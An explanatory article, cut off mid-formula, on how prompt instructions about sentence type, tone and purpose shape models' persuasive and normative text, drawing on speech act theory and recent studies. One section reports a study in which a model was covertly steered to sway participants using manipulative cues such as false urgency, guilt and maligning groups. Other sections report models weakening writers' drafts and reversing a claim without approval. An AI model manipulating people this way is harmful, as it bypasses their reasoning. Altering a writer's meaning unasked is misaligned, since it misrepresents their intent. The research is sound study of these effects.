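# How instructions on tone, sentence type and purpose shape persuasive and normative text from language models

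## What does it mean to set the sentence type, tone or purpose of a model's text?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. People use it by writing a prompt, which is a request, a question or a set of directions for the model to continue from. Developers who build a product on a model usually add their own directions, called the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. A prompt can set the subject of the text and also how the model writes it, for example by requiring only statements, no exclamation marks, a warm tone or as much persuasiveness as possible.

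Such rules are used in many settings. AI companies publish policies on how their models should behave, and these partly cover manner, such as how firmly a model should give advice. Engineers use one model to write training examples for another and specify the style of the examples in the prompt. Psychologists need pairs of messages that differ only in warmth or urgency, and a model can produce hundreds of them. A tutoring product may restrict its model to asking questions. A health department or water company may want its public messages to urge people to do something without sounding like orders.

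Suppose the water company's prompt asks for a notice urging households to use less water, in declarative sentences only, calm in tone, with no commands. That prompt sets four separate things, and a prompt writer can easily name one of them and mean another. "Declarative sentences only" sets the sentence type, which is the grammatical form. "No commands" restricts the speech act, which is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, ordering or advising. "Calm" sets the tone, which is the attitude the text conveys to its reader. "Urging households to use less water" sets the purpose, which is the effect the company wants the notice to have.

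### Grammar and force

Sentence type is the simplest of the four. Sadock's *Speech Acts* treats declarative, interrogative and imperative as mutually exclusive forms. Grammars of English usually add the exclamative, as in "What a lot of water we waste!" Each form suits a range of acts. Declaratives suit stating, claiming and testifying, while imperatives suit requesting, demanding and commanding. But grammar alone doesn't determine which act a sentence performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers call the kind and strength of speech act that an utterance carries its illocutionary force.

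The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. His lectures, published in 1962 as *How to do things with Words*, separated three acts that happen together whenever someone speaks. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* uttering them, such as warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* uttering them, such as convincing or alarming someone. If the company prints "Households should use less water this month", printing that meaningful sentence is the locution, and advising households is the illocution. If a family leaves the paddling pool empty as a result, the company has also performed a perlocution.

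Austin had a rough test for telling illocutionary acts from perlocutionary ones. A speaker can argue by saying "I argue that" and warn by saying "I warn you that", but nobody convinces anyone by saying "I convince you that". The test sometimes fails. Sadock notes that threatening seems to be an illocutionary act, yet nobody threatens by saying "I threaten you with a failing grade".

To sort the illocutionary acts themselves, John Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, proposed five classes, which most later work still uses. With examples from the water company, they are:

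- Representatives, now more often "assertives", commit the speaker to something being the case. ("The reservoir has fallen since April.")
- Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something. ("Please take shorter showers.")
- Commissives commit the speaker to a future action. ("We will mend leaks within two days.")
- Expressives convey a feeling or attitude about a fact that the speaker takes for granted. ("Thank you for last month's savings.")
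- Declarations make something so by announcing it, usually because an institution gives the speaker that power. ("A hosepipe ban is now in force.")

The name "declaration" is misleading, because declarative sentences can also perform other speech acts, as those about the reservoir and the leaks do. The hosepipe ban complicates the company's prompt, since Searle counts making a law as both a declaration and a directive. A model could announce a legally binding ban in a calm declarative sentence.

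Searle based the classes partly on what he called direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a story adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists match. If the cart had differed from the husband's list, the cart would have been wrong, but if it had differed from the detective's list, the detective would have made the error. Directives work like the husband's list and assertions like the detective's.

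Directives range from modest suggestions to fierce insistence, and they include urging and advising. Searle also counts questions, because a question is an attempt to get the hearer to answer. Someone who writes "no directives" in a prompt but means "no commands" therefore rules out too much. A notice with no directives could not urge households to do anything, at least not openly. On the later account by Searle and Daniel Vanderveken that the encyclopedia summarises, a command has the same aim as a request but also relies on the speaker's position of authority.

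### Four sentences from the water notice

Here is how four candidate sentences fare against the two rules that are easiest to state.

| Sentence | Sentence type | Likely reading | "Declaratives only" | "No commands" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households should use less water this month. | declarative | advice | passes | passes |
| Use less water. | imperative | order or firm advice | breaks | probably breaks |
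| You must use less water. | declarative | order | passes | breaks |
| Would you let a neighbour's tap run dry? | interrogative | reproach | breaks | passes |

"You must use less water" is a declarative sentence, so a checker that looked only for imperatives and question marks would accept it, but it can still be an order. Austin compared similar sentences and wrote that "You ought to shut it" resembles "I advise you to shut it", while "You must shut it" may resemble either an order or advice. Which one it resembles depends on the circumstances, above all on who is speaking. On a leaflet from neighbours, "You must use less water" is strong advice. A household would probably take the same words from a water company as an order, because the company can often restrict supply or seek fines.

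The prompt writer could respond by banning "must" and "have to", verb forms that mark duty and that linguists call deontic modals. But "should" is also a deontic modal, so banning the whole group would remove the best sentence in the table. The model would then have to urge people by describing consequences, as in "Using less water this month would keep the reservoir open for swimming." The ban would still permit "We order every household to use less water", a declarative sentence with no modal that is about as plain a command as English allows. Austin called such sentences explicit performatives because the verb names the act that the speaker performs by uttering the sentence.

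The table's entry for "Use less water" is hedged because an imperative need not be a command. Austin lists permissions, entreaties, suggestions and warnings among the things an imperative can be, and "Shut it, if you like" is not an order. The doubt hardly matters for this prompt, since the sentence already fails on grammar, but it would matter a great deal under a prompt that banned commands and did not restrict grammar.

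### Saying one thing and doing another

Speakers often perform one act by way of another, and linguists call these indirect speech acts. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) illustrates the standard ways to make a request with the example of a noisy room. "Turn the music down" is a direct request or command. "Could you turn the music down?" has the form of a question about ability, and "The music is too loud" has the form of a complaint about a fact, but a neighbour who says either one is asking for quiet.

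Indirect requests follow some patterns. Sadock credits David Gordon and George Lakoff with observing that speakers often make them by asking whether the hearer can do something ("Can you take out the garbage?") or by stating what they want ("I'd like you to take out the garbage"). Both sentences accept "please" before the verb. "It's cold in here" can also prompt someone to close a window, but nobody says "It's please cold in here". So some indirect requests are grammatically marked as requests, while others depend entirely on the situation. The usual explanation for this indirectness is politeness, since a request imposes on the hearer and a question about ability leaves room to decline.

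A notice that reads "At this rate the reservoir will be empty by August" hints that people should use less water. The philosopher Rod Bertolet argues that in supposed indirect speech acts the speaker merely gives a sign of a hope or desire, and that we need not assume a second speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less sceptical that "Can you pass the salt?" is also a request, but doubts that asking a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" amounts to suggesting it. On either view the reservoir sentence is not a command. A prompt writer who wants to exclude hints as well needs to ask for that separately, though a notice without them would be rather odd.

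The purpose of a question is especially hard to tell from its wording. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) took 300 everyday questions and varied the situation around each one while keeping its wording fixed. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" means "Please close the window" when a timid guest says it to a host beside an open window. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and their intended readings, and human annotators then chose among five readings. Their consensus matched the intended reading close to 90% of the time when the question served as a rhetorical comment or an insult, and less often when it served as a request or an offer. "Would you let a neighbour's tap run dry?" belongs with the easier cases, since a company that prints it on a leaflet doesn't expect an answer. On the 400 hardest items, twelve language models, none newer than 2025, mostly scored around 60%, while people scored nearly 90%,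 so relying on a model for such judgments carries risks.

Grammatical form and function can also diverge across whole languages. Sadock and Arnold Zwicky surveyed about forty languages and found no clear case in which interrogatives look like imperatives, though Searle's view of questions as requests for information might suggest that they would. A rule about sentence type therefore classifies sentences differently from a rule about speech acts, and a prompt meant to control both has to include both rules.

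### Tone, purpose and the two kinds of text

Tone is harder to identify than grammar because writing lacks a speaker's voice. In Austin's example, a speaker can turn "It's going to charge" into a warning, a question or a protest by intonation alone. Austin thought punctuation and italics were crude substitutes, and that writers rely on adverbs and turns of phrase instead. Models do the same. "Households should use less water this month" and "Households should stop squandering water before the taps run dry" have the same sentence type and both give advice, but only the first is calm. No grammatical test distinguishes the two tones, and reasonable readers could disagree about a sentence halfway between.

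Setting a purpose such as persuasion raises a different difficulty, because persuading is a perlocution in Austin's scheme, an effect on the reader. A model can follow the instruction "be as persuasive as possible" by arguing, urging and giving reasons, and still persuade nobody. Researchers therefore need to measure the text and its effect on readers separately. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar confusion in work on harmful AI output, where "harm" sometimes meant what a system wrote and sometimes what the writing did to people. The paper uses Austin's terms to separate the two, treating the output as the illocutionary act and its consequences in the world as perlocutionary effects.

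Persuasive text is text that someone writes to change a reader's beliefs, attitudes or actions, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Normative text is about what ought, must or may be done, or about right and wrong. The two overlap in the water notice, where "Households should use less water this month" is both. "This rain barrel pays for itself in two summers" is persuasive but does not say what anyone ought to do. A by-law that requires owners to fit a water meter within a year is normative, though its drafters are not trying to persuade anyone. A sentence can also contain "should" without being normative, as in the forecast "The rain should arrive by Friday".

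Social psychologists use the word "norm" for both what people should do (an injunctive norm) and what people actually do (a descriptive norm). "Households should use less water" expresses an injunctive norm. "Most households on this street have cut their use" expresses a descriptive one, so it is a factual claim, like the detective's list, and not normative text. A company might well print it to persuade. The claim can be false, and a model that has no figures for the street has no basis for writing it, but none of the four rules in the prompt would prevent the model from doing so.

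### How a prompt acts on the text

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and a text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole text under plain sampling is

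$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A rule is part of $x$. "Declarative sentences only" should make "Households" a likelier first word and "Use" or "Would" less likely ones, but it seldom reduces their probability to zero, and if the model writes "Would", a question will probably follow. The chance of a breach grows with the length of the text. If each sentence had a 2% chance of breaking the rule, independently of the others, a ten-sentence notice would follow the rule throughout with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, so nearly one notice in five would contain a breach. (Independence is a simplification, since an early slip stays in the context and may make another likelier.) The procedure doesn't compare the finished notice with the rule unless somebody adds a check.

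Scholars dispute whether a program that works this way performs speech acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speech act requires a speaker who means something by the words. Someone who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing, and sceptics would say much the same of a model. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, traces that scepticism to Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer can manipulate symbols without understanding them, and to newer versions such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test. He contrasts the sceptics with Reto Gubelmann, who holds that the meaning of utterances rests on the practices of a community of speakers, and that a model can learn from the traces these practices leave in training data. Corvi and colleagues argue that treating model outputs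 as speech acts is a useful way for researchers to analyse text, a claim that does not depend on machine understanding.

We can judge whether a notice follows its prompt without settling the dispute. If the water company prints "You must use less water", the company has given an order, whoever or whatever drafted the sentence. The working test is how a reader would understand the words, given the apparent sender and the circumstances. Readers will sometimes disagree, and the sentence should then be judged borderline.

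## How do models write when the prompt sets no tone?

A rule such as "no commands" changes a text only if the model would otherwise have written commands. If the water company's model never writes them anyway, the company can't credit the rule for a notice without commands. Measuring a rule's effect therefore requires knowing how models write by default. Researchers have described those defaults for deontic modals, personal advice and the editing of other people's drafts.

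### Fewer "shoulds" than people write

In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted "must", "should", "ought to", "need to", "have to", "has to" and "had to" in text by people and by models. They used two existing corpora. One pairs short narratives from New York Times articles with GPT-4o's versions, and the other pairs people's answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance with ChatGPT's. They also built two smaller corpora by giving GPT-4o 150 fiction prompts that Reddit users had answered, and the questions behind 150 school essays, most of them persuasive.

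The models used the seven phrases less often than people in all four corpora. In the student essays, GPT-4o's rate was 25.3 per 10,000 words, against 52.9 for the students. In fiction it was 7.6 against 25.7. The gap was smaller for the answers to questions (21.8 against 29.2) and the news narratives (9.9 against 13.5). The prompts for the two smaller corpora included a little guidance on how to write. One asked for a natural narrative voice and the other told GPT-4o to write as a student, but the model's rate was still below the human rate in both.

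The human text had the higher rate in only 57% of the essay pairs and 55% of the story pairs. Many of the other pairs were ties, often with both rates at zero. Most of the gap between the averages comes from a minority of people who use such phrases heavily, which models seldom do.

The gap also differs by phrase. These are the rates per 10,000 words, averaged over the news narratives and the answers to questions, with two negative forms that the team counted separately:

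| Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| has to | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| had to | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| can't | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| cannot | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Hart and colleagues interpret this as a difference in the kind of obligation. "Have to" and "should" suit a person who is pressing someone else or feels pressed, while "must", "need to" and "cannot" are typical of regulations and instructions. In one pair of stories about a mother with an alarmingly princess-like daughter, the human writer's character cries "I have to, for my own safety!", while GPT-4o's character says "we really *need to* talk about these proposals".

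The split does not hold in every genre. In the student essays, GPT-4o hardly used "need to" (0.3 against 7.7), and in fiction it used "must" less than people did. Prompt writers therefore can't count on a preference for "must" and "need to" outside informational prose.

The overall shortfall also appears in other models and in personal advice. Given the same fiction prompts as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the seven phrases 9.7 times per 10,000 words. The team also counted the phrases in existing replies by eleven models to two sets of requests for personal advice. People's rates were 47.9 and 51.0, and the models' ranged from 11.9 to 33.5. The human rates for advice cover only replies of at least 50 words, which excluded nearly half of the human replies.

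How much does a count of words reveal about obligation? "Should" can express a forecast, "had to" often just narrates, and "can't" may mean that something is impossible. "Break up with him" is a command but scores zero on this count, and so does a numbered list of steps that begins "Acknowledge your feelings", a format that models like. A low rate of modals is thus compatible with a great many directives. (Models that judge text can be misled by the same words, "must" above all.)

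Judging whole replies partly answers this objection. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label replies to 3,027 personal questions as direct or indirect, where "indirect" covered hedging and offering suggestions instead of commands. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators in more than 83% of a test sample. On average, eight models used indirect language in 87% of replies, compared with 20% for people. The models' rates ranged from 55% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 98% for GPT-4o.

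*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) reports that human facilitators used slightly more hedging and empathetic words than a Llama model in the same role, so models do not always hedge more than people. The difference between models and people may be greatest in advice, because someone running a meeting has less reason to tell people what to do with their lives.

### Advice that stops short of "leave"

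The largest comparison of advice, Van Nuenen's *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), gave four models no instructions, only the body of each of 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice. The models, all small and inexpensive, were GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The study compared their replies with the highest-voted comment of reasonable length on each post.

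All the measures use word lists, and most are proportions. For example, a reply with nine hedges and one word like "definitely" would score 0.1 for certainty.

| Measure | Top comments | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: "clearly", "definitely" and the like, as a share of these plus hedges | 0.42 | 0.15–0.28 |
| Obligation: "should", "must" and the like, as a share of these plus "might", "could", "can" and similar | 0.40 | 0.09–0.20 |
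| Leaving: "leave", "break up" and the like, as a share of these plus "stay", "communicate" and similar | 0.58 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Therapy words such as "boundaries" and "healing", per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7–11.0 |
| Phrases that permit action, relative to phrases that only validate | 5:1 | 0.2:1–0.4:1 |

The models used terms for warning signs, such as "red flag" and "gaslighting", about as often as the commenters did. But they were much less likely to say "leave" or "you don't have to stay", and more likely to say "you deserve respect". Van Nuenen's title describes this pattern as recognising harm without authorising the person to act.

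Uncertainty about whether there was harm explains little of the gap between the models' advice and the top comments. On 891 posts, all four models chose a category involving harm when asked to classify the problem. Their advice on those posts still scored only 0.39 for leaving, against 0.64 for the top comments. On posts where no model chose such a category, their advice scored 0.28.

Van Nuenen also picked out 153 posts, mostly about abuse, infidelity or threats to safety, on which at least 70% of the human comments used leaving words. The top comments on these posts scored 0.87, and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. The models averaged 0.46, up from about 0.30 on all posts, which is roughly half the human score both times. They therefore seem to scale down the advice to leave by a fairly constant proportion. Van Nuenen concludes instead that the models cap directive advice however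 clear the case is, because the gap is widest where the community is most certain. This overstates the result, since choosing posts for their human leaving words guarantees a high human score, and the models' scores rose too.

The word lists are crude, since "communicate" counts towards staying even if the reply says to communicate with a lawyer. Still, when two people compared 50 pairs of replies, they agreed on which reply favoured leaving more in all 20 cases where both saw a clear difference. The choice of forum is a bigger limitation. Its readers vote for blunt verdicts, so the comparison is with unusually directive people, and friends or counsellors would probably be closer to the models.

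### What happens to drafts

Models can change the tone of a text when asked to revise it, even if the prompt doesn't mention tone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after comments from an expert. The team gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model and asked them to revise the essays. Measured with a lexicon that links words to emotions, the models increased positive words by 37–54%, words associated with trust by 17–53% and negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60%, which removed much of the first person.

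The team reports large changes even from edits it labels "minimal", but the prompt for those edits told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length of the essay and not how much of it changes. When the prompt asked for grammar corrections, the essays changed far less. On one measure of change in meaning, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits scored about 0.05 and its "minimal" edits between 0.24 and 0.29. A narrow instruction does restrain the model, though not perfectly. In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the claim that the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks into the claim that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and deleted the writer's "perhaps".

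In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who let the model write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without a model. Those essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no strong view on money may have been the most likely to let it write for them, so the model may not have caused all of the neutrality.

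Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve arguments and compared the results with the originals on 57 metrics. They included three versions of the same self-driving-car essays. Their most detailed results are for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

- Longer texts generally got shorter, while a set of very short arguments grew by about 40%.
- The model often merged sentences, between five and eight times per car essay, and rarely added or deleted whole ones.
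- The car essays lost between five and nine premises each, while the number of claims hardly changed. The software counts at most one premise per sentence, so merging accounts for some of this loss.
- Two reviewers, who did not know which text was which, preferred the improved one 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts.

The two studies disagree about positivity. Huber and Niklaus found no drift towards the positive, and average sentiment fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. One reason may be that their score offsets positive words against negative ones, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues counted each kind separately and found that both increased. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because positive words increased more than negative ones. The models and prompts also differed. In scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific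 Communication?* (2026) associates trust-related words with the human originals and anger-related words with the models' versions, but this trend did not recur in its set of paraphrased texts. An unconstrained edit is likely to change the emotional wording, but the direction is hard to predict.

It is also disputed whether models preserve the meaning of texts they edit. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when models polished or rephrased people's texts, the styles became more alike but the meaning was preserved. However, an edit can reverse one sentence while leaving most of an essay's content intact, as the Haiku example shows, and a measure averaged over whole texts could easily miss the reversal.

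### Formal books or trained politeness?

The two main explanations for the soft defaults point to different stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it on example requests with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually follows, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where somebody has marked the better one.

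Hart and colleagues mostly favour the first stage, arguing that models learned to express obligation from edited prose, which uses "have to" and "can't" less than everyday writing does. The models' rates fall within or below the range of American books published since 1920, which fits this account, as does the near absence of contractions. But if models copy published prose, they should most underuse phrases that have become rarer in books, and for the seven positive phrases the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction (−0.31). The account is also hard to test because it can explain both the surplus of "need to" in answers, by the instructional text in the training data, and the absence of that surplus from essays, by the persuasive text there.

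The gap recurs across eleven models, but this does not settle the question either, because their developers used similar web text for training and similar methods to turn base models into assistants.

Comparing one model at successive training stages is more informative. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using an updated version of the test by Cheng and colleagues. Indirectness and emotional validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three. A combined score that includes both rose from 41–53% in the base models to about 75–84%, and preference training then changed it by no more than four points. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) is consistent with this, as a base model came closest to human style overall.

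This is evidence against formal training text as the main source of indirect advice, because the base models had already been trained on that text. It is also evidence against preference training, at least as a separate stage. But other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuned models may have learned human preferences from it. Cheng and colleagues did find that the preferred answers in three preference datasets were more indirect than the rejected ones.

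The question remains open for the modals themselves. Hart and colleagues did not compare base models with their finished versions, and Yang and colleagues measured indirectness rather than individual words. Counting "should" and "have to" at each stage of training would be a fairly easy way to find out.

Whatever its origin, the habit is partly a matter of style rather than ability. When van Nuenen added one sentence telling the models to respond as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, but the gap in permission to act grew by 77%.

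### Is the softening a fault?

One forum poster described a husband who monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour, told her that she did not need his permission to live her life, and advised her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. If the husband is dangerous, the gentler reply could do real harm. Wording may also matter in less dramatic cases. Hart and colleagues cite experiments by Kuang and Bicchieri (2024) in which telling people what they should do affected compliance more than describing what others do. Hart and colleagues leave open whether a text with fewer modals also has less effect.

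However, a model has only one party's account, which it cannot check, and it usually gets no information about what happened next. It cannot tell whether the poster has money or anywhere to go. Reddit's commenters can't either, as van Nuenen acknowledges, and their certainty may partly reflect familiar stories. Cheng and colleagues warn that confident advice can backfire when it is wrong, and cite research suggesting that people accept polite advice more readily than harsh orders.

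Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what the advice concludes from how it is delivered. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the test by Cheng and colleagues for counting warmth as a fault even when a reply reaches a correct and independent conclusion. Replies written to score well on that test by being cold mostly failed *FIGS*'s own standard for appropriate validation. A model could tell the woman kindly, and without using "must", that her husband's behaviour is controlling and that she should plan a safe way out, and the softer wording would be a virtue. Replacing the plan with couples counselling would change the advice itself, which looks like a mistake given the facts she described.

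A model has less room for such judgment when it edits, because the writer has already decided how strong the text should be. If the water company drafts "Households should use less water" and the model returns "Households may wish to consider using less water", the model has weakened the advice to a suggestion that nobody at the company approved. In a by-law, changing "must" to "should" could remove a legal duty. Deleting "perhaps" from the essay on self-driving cars was also an error, because it made the claim stronger than the writer had made it.

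## What changes in the text when a model is told to persuade or to stay neutral?

A model that softens advice by default can also strengthen or weaken a text on request. To measure the effect of that request, researchers need to compare the result with what the same model does when asked only to reword the text. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) makes this comparison with a dataset called Persuasive-Pairs.

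GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B rewrote short English passages that already contained some persuasion, such as clickbait headlines, appeals for charity donations, propaganda in the news and lines from US presidential debates. The models rewrote half of the passages to sound more persuasive and half to sound less so. The rewrites date from April 2024, so the results describe old models.

Three annotators judged each of the 2,697 pairs. They chose the text with the more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, with no option for a tie. The team converted these ratings to 1, 2 or 3, with a plus sign if the original $X$ sounded more persuasive and a minus sign if the rewrite $X'$ did. The score of a pair is the average over its $n$ annotators:

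$$PS(X \mid X') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i \in \{-3,-2,-1,1,2,3\}.$$

Suppose the original is "Households should use less water this month" and the rewrite is "Every household must act now to save our precious reservoir". Ratings of −3, −3 and −2 would average about −2.7. A score near zero could mean that the texts barely differ or that the annotators disagreed. The scale measures only how persuasive the language sounds.

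The team then trained a small regression model to predict the score from the two texts, so they could test new models and prompts without new annotators. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, compared with 0.39 for predictions based only on the difference in length.

All the models could make the language more or less persuasive, but they were better at making it less so. Annotators usually agreed that a text was less persuasive when the model had been told to tone it down, but agreed less often that it was more persuasive when the model had been told to strengthen it. One reason may be that the originals were already persuasive, which left less room to strengthen them. Words typical of the stronger versions included "must", "every", "truly" and "shocking", while those typical of the weaker ones included "might", "potentially" and "it seems". The system prompt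 had suggested loaded language and exaggeration, which probably explains some of this vocabulary. A writer who asks for less persuasive wording may therefore also get less certain claims.

When the prompt asked only for a paraphrase, the effect on persuasiveness depended on the system prompt. As "a helpful assistant", every model tested made the passages less persuasive on average. The team also gave Llama 3 various personas, which are roles that a system prompt assigns to a model. As a journalist for a tabloid magazine, it usually made the passages more persuasive. Among the right-wing politician personas, more extreme ones produced more persuasive paraphrases, and only the centre-right one made the passages less persuasive. These persona results come from one model and from predicted scores. Still, a water company whose system prompt describes "a passionate defender of our rivers" should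 expect a pushier notice even when it only asks the model to reword one.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

A model can also use persuasive techniques when it is just answering a question. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 popular Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered them in conversations with a simulated user, who replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting or correcting the model. Every combination of question, model and style ran once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

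Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using an existing taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques in 15 families, from logical appeals and encouragement to threats and deception. Of the 7,657 replies written without any request to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of replies and framing, which presents a matter in a particular light, in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% of replies overall, but in 53.1% of those about mental health.

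The near-total figure reflects the taxonomy more than the models. If giving reasons counts as a logical appeal, most competent explanations contain one, and logical appeals were most common (82%) on the forum for simple explanations. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that containing a technique does not make a message evidently persuasive. Only 63.4% of top Reddit comments on the same posts contained a technique. The comments used logic less than the models did, and negative emotion and personal testimony more.

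Comparing the two prompts is more informative, because the same broad labels apply to both. When the prompt asked for persuasion, logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies and framing to about 53%. In every model except Qwen3, at least one technique rose by over 20 percentage points. Reflective thinking, where a reply encourages the user to think the matter through, fell from about 21% to 3.7%.

### Rational and emotional appeals

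A prompt can also specify the kind of persuasion. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to change somebody's mind about controversial subjects such as the death penalty and climate change. One prompt asked for emotional arguments and another for rational ones. The team then used a program to calculate the percentage of words in different psychological categories.

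The emotional prompt produced more emotional words, but also more words in most of the categories the team chose as signs of rational persuasion, including insight, certainty and tentativeness. The team concludes that emotional prompts can still generate complex rational arguments, but word counts are weak evidence for that. For example, "Imagine knowing you could have saved the river" contains several words about thought and possibility but gives no reason for anything. Words about causes are probably a better sign of argument, and most models used more of those under the rational prompt or a baseline prompt that specified no style. Words for anger were also more common under the rational prompt than the emotional one, so the rational texts were not necessarily calmer.

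The difference was clearer when four researchers checked 517 of the replies for the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence. Under the rational prompt, the models relied mainly on authority and social proof, meaning what other people do or believe. Under the emotional prompt, they used social proof even more and added appeals to liking, scarcity and the reader's earlier commitments. For the water notice, a rational appeal might be "Hydrologists recommend shorter showers", and an emotional one "You have always looked after this river". Asking for rational arguments does not guarantee sound ones, since a model can make up expert recommendations.

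The baseline is of limited use for comparison because it also asked the models to persuade and, unlike the other two prompts, left out the reader's gender and personality. Differences from the baseline may therefore reflect those details instead of the style of persuasion.

### Manipulation on request

Some instructions go further and ask for manipulation, which influences people by bypassing their ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, with one study for each of three domains in the UK, the US and India. In public policy, participants considered whether to support a proposal. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two fictitious supplements.

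Participants recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and recorded it again. They then had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The team randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- With explicit steering, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
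- With non-explicit steering, the model had the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

Researchers used a language model, called a judge model, to check responses for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They counted cues only in the public policy conversations because they had validated the judge model there. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

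The lower figure comes from a model that was still secretly trying to win the participant over, so it is not the rate for an ordinary assistant. It is also a rate per response, and every conversation had at least five exchanges. If responses were independent, the probability of at least one cue in five responses would be $1 - 0.912^5$, or about 37%, under non-explicit steering and about 84% under explicit steering.

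Using over three times as many cues often made no detectable difference to participants. In public policy, both kinds of conversation were more effective than the cards on three of the four outcomes, but neither was more effective than the other. Explicit steering was better at strengthening existing views in finance and at reversing views in health. Talking to the non-explicitly steered model about supplements was less likely to strengthen people's views than reading the cards. Results from India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

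Participants were more likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons. Such appeals may put people off, but the model may also have used them when a participant was already resisting. The study shows that an instruction to manipulate changes the text a great deal, but it gives much weaker evidence about which of those changes shift beliefs.

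### Rewriting for calm

The opposite instruction asks a model to remove emotion or slant and leave everything else alone. Testing it means measuring the change in tone and also checking that the meaning has survived. One common check uses embeddings, which represent a text as a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For an original with embedding $\mathbf{a}$ and a rewrite with embedding $\mathbf{b}$, the similarity is

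$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert},$$

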